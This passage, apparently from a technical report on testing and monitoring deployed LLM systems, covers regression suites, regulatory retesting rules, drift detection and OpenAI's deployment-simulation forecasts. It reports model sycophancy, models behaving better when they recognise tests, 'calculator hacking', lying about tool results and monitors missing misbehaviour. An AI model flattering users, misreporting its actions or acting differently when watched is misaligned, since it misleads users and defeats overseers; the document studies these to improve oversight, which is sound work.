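The 40 new failures include 22 partial refunds, while only two partial refunds changed from fail to pass. The pass rate in that group fell from 90% to 70%. If the two versions were equally good at partial refunds, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, even after correcting for testing ten groups. The other nine groups improved from 810 passes to 840, so the overall pass rate hid the drop.

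To separate real regressions from chance failures, the team runs the 40 cases another 20 times on each version. It leaves out the original runs because it selected these cases for having passed on the old version and failed on the new one, so including those runs would exaggerate the decline. The team treats a regression as confirmed if a case's pass rate falls by at least 50 percentage points, a drop that rarely happens by chance with 20 runs per version. Suppose this confirms 20 regressions. Of these, 17 involve partial refunds, and the other three are essential cases in which the agent reveals another customer's address.

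Those three cases block the release, whatever happens to the average. A wrong address might put a customer in danger, and 50 better answers about delivery times would not make up for that. The retailer should also check how the old version handles the three cases, since keeping it is safer only if it protects the addresses. Here it does, so it stays in service while the engineers repair the new one.

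If the repair is a new prompt, the whole suite has to run again, because the edit could break one of the groups that improved. The suite also needs new partial refund cases, since the engineers have read the ones that failed. Rolling back may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the old model. Ma and colleagues tested five models, four of which OpenAI had already scheduled for retirement. Without the old model, the retailer would have to send partial refund and address requests to human staff until the repair was ready.

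### When to retest, and how much

Under Zhou's framework, a team reruns the frozen test suite when it changes the model, the model's provider, the prompts, the way the system ranks retrieved documents, or a large part of the documents. Badagi and colleagues add production incidents and a daily schedule as triggers. The daily run matters because a provider can change a model without announcing it, and a team that retests only after planned changes would miss this.

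A single customer message may pass through several prompts, such as one that checks it for danger, one that classifies it and one that writes the answer. When a team edits one of them, Badagi and colleagues would retest that prompt and every later one that depends on its output. A new model version requires testing all the prompts. After an incident, they would examine the affected prompt and the steps before it.

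Zhou suggests that a small prompt edit might need only part of the suite, whereas a new provider or a wider role for the agent might need the full suite and a new round of attacks. Running only part of the suite saves money, but a small edit can affect work that seems unrelated to it, as Anthropic's word limits did. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, after every change to Claude Code's system prompt. That rule is better for system prompts because they influence every answer.

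A partial test is reasonable if the team can list the cases that a change could affect and explain why the others are safe. It should also run a random sample of the supposedly safe cases, in case the explanation is wrong. For the retailer, the rules might be:

| Trigger | Retest before release |
|---|---|
| New model version or provider | Full suite and hidden release set |
| Edit to the system prompt | Full suite |
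| Edit to the prompt that summarises orders | Cases that use the summary, later steps that depend on it, and a random sample of the rest |
| New tool or permission | Full suite and new cases for the harm it makes possible |
| New returns policy | Corrected answers for the affected cases, then those cases and a random sample |
| Change to servers or request routing | Full suite through the same route that customers use |
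| Incident | The failed case, similar new cases and any earlier steps that could have caused it |

Small changes can also add up. The retailer could require a full retest after every fifth partial one, or every three months if that comes sooner. These limits are arbitrary, but setting them in advance prevents an engineer from calling each change too small for a full retest.

Zhou acknowledges that the framework sets no specific thresholds and that researchers have not yet tested it across several organisations. The framework's advice is sensible engineering, but no one has measured how many failures it prevents.

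### Retesting rules for medical devices and general-purpose AI

US medical regulation goes further, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve both the planned changes and the tests for them. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can update a device that uses AI without making a new submission each time.

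The plan describes each intended change, the method for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. It also sets the acceptance criteria. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can release any update that follows the plan and meets the criteria. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same arrangement in the current version of the guidance, which the FDA issued in August 2025.

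If an update misses a criterion, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission before releasing it. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or a court order. The manufacturer also cannot lower the criterion without telling the FDA, because changes to an authorised plan generally need FDA review. These rules solve the problem with PREP-Eval's tolerance of deviations, at least where a regulator has the staff and legal power to enforce the plan.

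Another FDA rule sets a fixed reference version, much like the retailer's. Some manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version that preceded any changes under the plan. They can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This makes it harder for small losses to accumulate from one device to the next.

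The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining a skin-lesion detector on more images, but a vendor replacing an entire general-purpose model would be much harder to describe in advance. The retailer can use the fixed criteria, though it can't predict every change it will need to test.

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers providers of models that pose systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, under the code, providers carry out lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" during development, complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and continue to monitor it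 afterwards.

Providers must also define measurable levels of risk in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this stops them from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. But providers choose the acceptable level themselves, so the Code is better at preventing late changes to a threshold than at preventing a lax one. The FDA, by contrast, reviews the criteria before a manufacturer can use them.

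The Code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for models released before August 2025. The retailer still needs to run its own tests, because the chapter covers models, not the systems other companies build with them.

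### What release tests missed at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

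The release tests had generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the test and trial results. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a particularly poor safeguard because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, so the trial partly rewarded the same tendency that the training had strengthened.

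Registering the existing tests would not have prevented the release, since the model passed them. A registered rule for objections might have helped, such as one that two independent complaints from expert testers would delay a release until someone had investigated them. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would let behavioural problems block a launch, even on qualitative evidence.

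The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI initially thought that together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing one change at a time helps find causes, but the team still has to test the final combination.

OpenAI made a more open trade-off in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one released three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a mental-health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The new score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the old one presumably has a similar error, so the drop is unlikely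 to be due to chance.

The tests detected the declines, and OpenAI published them. Less flattery may be worth some loss of accuracy, but the company can argue this more convincingly if it sets the acceptable loss before seeing the scores.

Anthropic's tests failed for a different reason in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

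The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all those answers had been wrong, the average pass rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point, too little for an ordinary regression suite to detect reliably. Then a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The harm was also uneven, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message.

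Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. A test suite that runs only on a developer's test server could miss a routing fault.

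In December 2024, Anthropic found a problem related to the fault with the most probable word and added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding. Testing for the original failure at that point would have been worthwhile, but the test might still have passed, because the bug appeared only under certain conditions and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

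The April 2026 account of Claude Code describes two changes besides the word limits. In March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed, and it reversed the change a month later. A trial that asked users to choose between the two might have corrected that judgement, but more test cases would not have.

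The other change was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff, and it took 15 days to remove the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which most test suites never include. The retailer's simulated customers probably all reply within seconds, so the retailer should have some of them leave in the middle of a refund and come back the next morning.

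## Detecting changes in a system already in use

The retailer can retest its agent after every change it knows about, but it also has to monitor the agent in use, because a vendor may alter a model without announcing it and customers may start asking for different things. Suppose a program checks a random sample of 200 real conversations each day for serious errors, such as a promise that breaks the returns policy. The agent normally makes such an error in 1% of conversations. If the rate seems to rise to 3%, the engineers need to know whether the rise is real and what caused it.

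### Four possible causes

If a deployed system's scores change, the vendor may have altered the model, an engineer may have changed the software around it, customers may have begun sending different requests, or the grader may have started scoring differently. Engineers can test each explanation while holding the other factors fixed.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
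| Grader | Regrade January's stored answers with today's grader | The same answers get different scores |
| Vendor's model | Send fixed prompts straight to the model, bypassing the retailer's software | The answers differ from the stored ones by more than repeated runs usually do |
| Surrounding software | Replay stored requests through the whole agent | The agent does worse, although the model's direct answers have not changed |
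| Customers' requests | Compare the mix of requests, and the error rate for each type, with January's | The replay gives the old error rate, but the mix has changed |

Testers should check the grader first, because doing so takes few resources and the other comparisons rely on its scores. The grader is often a language model too, so its vendor can also change it without notice.

When the engineers replay a conversation, a stored customer message may make no sense if the agent now replies differently, because the customer was responding to what the old agent wrote. The engineers can avoid this by keeping the stored conversation up to a certain point and asking the agent only for its next message. For the replay, they also need the dated copies of the orders and the returns policy from the January record.

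A shift in requests could explain the whole rise, even if the agent hasn't changed. If it makes serious errors in 0.5% of routine requests and 5.5% of disputed refunds, growth in disputes from 10% to 50% of conversations would raise the overall rate from 1% to 3%. In that case, rolling back the model wouldn't help, and the retailer would do better to send more disputes to human staff. A replay also misses errors on types of request that didn't exist in January, such as those from the second-hand marketplace, so somebody has to read new conversations too.

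### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. To see how much of the change was noise, they also ran the same version twice on an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but only 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

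Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, the share of its answers to programming problems that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and graded the answers again, the March score stayed at 52% but the June score rose to 70%. The June version would therefore have been better for someone copying code from a chat window, but it would have broken a product that ran the answers automatically.

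The result on prime numbers caused more argument. The first version of the study tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither was any good at the task. The reply concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence that it had lost ability.

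Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, and the revised test gave the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The reply excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even. The March version could recognise many of the easy composites. The June version usually skipped the reasoning that the prompt asked for, and its answers averaged 4 characters instead of 638. The study shows that an unchanged prompt stopped working, which matters to anyone whose product depends on it, but it does not show that GPT-4 had become incapable of the task.

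### Log-probability tracking

OpenAI had openly released the March and June models as different versions. Finding an unannounced change requires frequent testing, and benchmarks are expensive to run every few hours. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method needs only one token of output per test.

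Before choosing its next token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few, usually between 5 and 20. Most changes to a model shift these numbers slightly, even if the model still chooses the same word. The method works as follows:

1. Every hour, send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Save the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because successive requests may go to different machines.
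3. Average each token's log probability over the latest 24 samples and over the 24 before them. If a token is missing from a sample, use the lowest value in that sample.
4. Calculate the average gap between the two windows, S = (1/n) × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens.
5. Raise an alarm if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

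An S of 1.0 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The comparison with recent values prevents constant alarms from models whose numbers are always noisy.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the approach on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, using a standard statistical test in place of the alarm rule. The approach gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one in about 92% of comparisons, against 88% for a set of 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this approach would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

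### What 189 endpoints showed

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. On average, they tracked each endpoint for about 12 weeks. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a company that relied on one endpoint would see a suspected change about every 14 months.

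Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though the original models never change and anyone can download them. This is partly because providers that mainly host open-weight models ran about 80% of the endpoints. But these providers' endpoints still changed roughly four times as often per year of tracking as those of OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined. The exact ratio is uncertain because those three providers had only three changes in total, none of them at OpenAI.

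In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside these companies can say how many of the 37 alarms were correct.

A real change may also be harmless. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. New hardware can shift the probabilities. The method cannot distinguish such cases from a damaged model, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to run the regression suite.

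The method can also miss changes. A provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token, or recognise the test prompt and treat it differently. Chauvin and colleagues think both are unlikely in practice. A more common obstacle is that many providers don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 23% of working endpoints did.

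### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box test for the other endpoints, which uses only the model's visible output. The test relies on prompts for which two tokens almost tie as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives only one of them.

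The tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps any whose answers differ. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five of these prompts and, at each check, compares them with three new answers per prompt. The researchers found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

Hourly checks with the new test would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier black-box method cost $67 for slightly worse detection. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper, so the new test is most useful when a provider hides the probabilities.

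In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A company that missed the changelog entry could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

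*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares longer texts, using features such as word count and emotional tone. With 3,000 fictional book reviews from Llama 3, the method could detect one extra line in the system prompt, which told the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The reviews became less positive on average, though no single review looked suspicious. Small differences in a mixture of two models were much harder to detect. When the share of texts from the second model differed by 3 percentage points between two samples, reliable detection from word counts took 11,000 texts. A 2-point difference took 22,000, and the method never detected a 1-point difference. These experiments mostly used models that OpenAI has since retired, but the sample sizes suggest that text statistics are a poor way to find a fault in a small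 share of traffic.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes drift, where an endpoint changes but the provider still regards it as the same model, from substitution, where the provider swaps in another model, sometimes to deceive customers. It cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports some progress. Its test uses a few hundred requests, which cost only cents, to detect a provider that replaces the model for 10% of requests. The test also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints, which is difficult because honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways. A fault as rare as Anthropic's misrouting was at first would be much harder to detect.

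### When to raise an alarm

All these methods show whether a model has changed, but the retailer also needs to know whether its agent has got worse. It can check this with the daily sample of 200 conversations, in which the grader should find about two errors at an error rate of 1% and about six at 3%. However, a day with five errors would occur about once a month even if the error rate stayed at 1%.

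Change-point detection is the statistical problem of noticing such a shift soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms. The simplest rule sets a limit for each day, but it can miss a run of days that are all slightly bad. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, combines the evidence from successive days. The retailer starts with a total of zero. Each day it adds the number of errors and subtracts four, which is halfway between two and six. If the total falls below zero, the retailer resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as five.

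Suppose the grader finds 2, 1, 3, 7, 5 and 6 errors on successive days. The total stays at zero for the first three days, then rises to 3, 4 and 6, which triggers the alarm on the sixth day. The last day the total was zero is an estimate of when the change began, as *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) explains for a different use of the method. Here that is the third day, so engineers looking for the cause should start with what changed around then.

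The rules below differ in how often they raise a false alarm and how quickly they detect a rise in the error rate to 3%. The figures assume independent conversations and a normal error rate of exactly 1%.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more errors in a day | 62 days | 1.8 days |
| 7 or more errors in a day | 230 days | 2.5 days |
| 8 or more errors in a day | 990 days | 3.9 days |
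| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 630 days | 2.6 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 2,200 days | 3.1 days |

CUSUM with a threshold of 5 is better on both measures than waiting for eight errors in a day. Its advantage is greater for smaller changes. If the error rate rises only to 2%, CUSUM takes about 12 days to raise an alarm, compared with about 20 for the eight-error rule.

A higher threshold always means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a general rule for choosing it. If each day's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is after the change than before it, a threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ days before a false alarm. For any given false-alarm rate, no method can reduce the delay below a certain minimum. CUSUM comes close to this minimum when false alarms are very rare, according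 to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026). To shorten the delay much further without more false alarms, the retailer would have to grade more conversations.

Whether a three-day delay is acceptable depends on how many conversations the agent handles. At 5,000 a day, the extra 2% means about 300 additional serious errors before the alarm.

The calculation is also sensitive to the normal error rate. If the true rate were 1.5%, CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise a false alarm about every 75 days instead of every 2,200. A baseline of 2,000 conversations with 20 errors could not rule out a rate of 1.5%, so the retailer should collect several months of data before relying on these figures. Conversations that fail for the same reason on the same day, such as during a sale, would also cause more false alarms.

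The retailer should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. Xie suggests options such as an audit, human review, switching to a fallback system, or suspending one feature. A sensible first step would be to send disputed refunds to staff while the engineers work through the four possible causes. Xie also points out that guarantees calculated under the old conditions may no longer hold after a change. If disputes now make up half of all conversations, the retailer needs a new baseline, but it should set one only after deciding that the new error rate is acceptable. Otherwise the alarm would stop flagging an error rate that may still be too high.

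### Failures that nobody reports

The daily sample counts only the errors that the grader can recognise. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes what remains hard to measure, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The report collects experts' views and does not estimate how common each problem is, but several clearly apply to the retailer.

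Complaints are an unreliable guide to whether a system has changed. One workshop participant said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Some users may not know they can report a problem. A customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids has no reason to complain. The number of complaints can also change when the agent has not. For example, complaints may double if the retailer makes its complaint button easier to find.

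Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable, and that logs may be scattered across several systems. For example, the grader can see that a customer claimed to have returned a pair of shoes, but not whether the warehouse received them. The retailer could match refunds with warehouse records every month, which would reveal some errors that cannot be found by reading the conversations. Privacy rules may limit how much of this data it can combine.

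The experts had not settled how often to monitor, or how large a departure from normal should prompt action. Some harms are also spread across so many interactions that no single incident report would show them. A retailer's agent that gives slightly worse service to customers with poor English might never make an obvious error. The retailer would notice only by comparing groups of customers, which requires knowing which group each customer belongs to.

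Staff can check the grader by reading a random sample of the conversations it passed. If the grader misses half of all serious errors, the true rate rose from 2% to 6% when the measured rate rose from 1% to 3%. If the agent starts making a new kind of error that the grader always misses, the measured rate won't change. These checks need a fair amount of reading. Even if staff find no errors in a sample of 200, the true rate among all passed conversations could still be about 1.5%, which is more than the 1% that the grader normally finds.

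## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

Monitoring finds a failure only after customers have encountered it. Developers would rather know before release how often a new version will fail in ordinary use. They can forecast that rate and later compare it with the rate that monitoring finds. This forecast is harder to make than the retailer's March prediction, which covered 2,000 test conversations that the team had chosen itself.

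### Predictions as a test of understanding

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan proposed judging how well developers understand their models by having them predict test results. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of one set of tests and then predicts the results of a second set without running it. In Chan's main example, a regulator writes the second set, describes it in detail, and asks the developer whether the model will succeed at each task. A developer who does little better than chance probably can't predict how the model will behave in the real world either, so the regulator might demand more tests or block the release.

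Chan gives 50% as the chance level for yes-or-no questions, which is right only if the model succeeds at about half the tasks. If it succeeds at 90% of them, somebody who knows nothing about it can answer "yes" every time and be right 90% of the time. It is better to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, as Chan also suggests. Underestimating a danger harms society more than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes only underestimates will encourage developers to exaggerate. Chan therefore suggests that the regulator also grade the developer's reasoning, or penalise consistent overestimates.

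Chan concedes that a developer who doubts its tests could run more of them instead of predicting anything. This is a good objection to forecasting when more tests are available, but it is weaker for failures in real use, which nobody can observe before release.

OpenAI had already registered predictions for GPT-4, though about its ability rather than its failures. According to its GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), staff predicted the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training finished. They extrapolated from smaller models, some trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report doesn't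 link to the registration, so outsiders cannot compare the original predictions with the published ones.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI now forecasts failures in ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
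2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the grader's instructions for each. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The model writes only one new reply, as in the retailer's replays of stored conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

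The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way. It left out business customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

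One advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated conversations, according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

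### Three hypotheses and a scoring rule

The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- **H1**, the primary one, was that simulation would forecast failure rates better than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2.
- **H2** was that it would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories.
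- **H3** was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of replies.

Failure rates on Challenging Prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert them into estimates of real failure rates. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating the test results of three earlier models to their real failure rates, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. A line fitted to three points is not very reliable, which makes this baseline easier to beat.

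For H1 and H2, they scored each forecast with the binomial negative log-likelihood:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast failure rate, N the number of replies and K the number of failures. The loss is smaller when the forecast gave the actual result a higher probability. It is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the rate they believe.

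Suppose the retailer forecasts a failure rate of 1.5% and then finds 40 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 2%. Its loss is

−[40 ln 0.015 + 1,960 ln 0.985] = 168.0 + 29.6 = 197.6

If the team had assumed that the 1.8% from its pilot would continue, the loss would have been

−[40 ln 0.018 + 1,960 ln 0.982] = 160.7 + 35.6 = 196.3

The no-change forecast scored better than the team's by 1.3, even though the result was well within the team's registered range. A forecast of exactly 2% would have scored 196.1.

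A single failure would make the loss infinite if the forecast were zero. The researchers therefore calculated the rate for K failures in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so a simulation of 200,000 replies with no failures gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

The significance test divides each loss by the number of replies, subtracts the baseline's loss, and averages the differences over the categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of these that give an average at least as favourable to simulation as the observed average.

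This rule gives common failures much more weight. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is about 100 times as large when the failure occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as when it occurs three times. That makes sense for predicting the total number of failures, but a reply that helps an extremist may do far more harm than an invented fact. Williams and colleagues say they care more about how many times too high or too low a forecast is. They used that measure to describe most of their results, but thought it unsuitable for the statistical tests.

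### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

To check H3, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed there would be at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. They accepted a 5% overall risk of missing any kind common enough to matter, or 0.5% for each of the ten.

A failure that should appear 20 times on average will appear fewer than ten times in about 0.5% of samples. The detection threshold is therefore

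20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

or about one reply in 35,000. With 10,000 replies, the retailer's threshold under the same assumptions would be 0.2%.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with H3. But the calculation shows only that a common enough failure would be in the sample, not that the audit would detect it. If the audit needed 100 examples to detect a failure, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%. A failure that it always missed could be arbitrarily common.

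The direct evidence that the audit works is one retrospective success. In simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit detected "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. This was the only significant new misalignment that the researchers knew of in the four releases, and it was relatively common.

An experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that perfect detection is an optimistic assumption. OpenAI's internal coding agents have a different monitor, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When staff removed a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95% of the severity-3 examples at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these examples.

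Even a perfect audit would miss rare failures. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a failure with a rate just below the threshold would occur almost 3,000 times a day, so developers also need tests that search for rare and severe failures.

### Which forecasts came true

The study's best-known result is that simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes in failure rates more often than Challenging Prompts did. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts cover, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation was right for 84% of the larger changes.

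Simulation did better on the larger changes, but the gap somewhat overstates its advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. Without those cases, simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, and nine of the 13 larger changes come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers studied only in hindsight.

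The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually fairly close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better or worse than this:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
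| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools, but the primary hypothesis failed. Simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). When Williams and colleagues compared the two forecasts by multiplicative error, simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories with larger changes but only three of the other nine. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in those categories the simulation's errors were larger than the change itself.

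Without the fabricated-facts category, simulation would have had the lower average loss, though the difference might not have been significant. Leaving the category out could be defended, because OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 system card that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in it. But the researchers had registered all 20 categories, so readers would have noticed if one were missing.

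### The 21-fold error

For calculator hacking, the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

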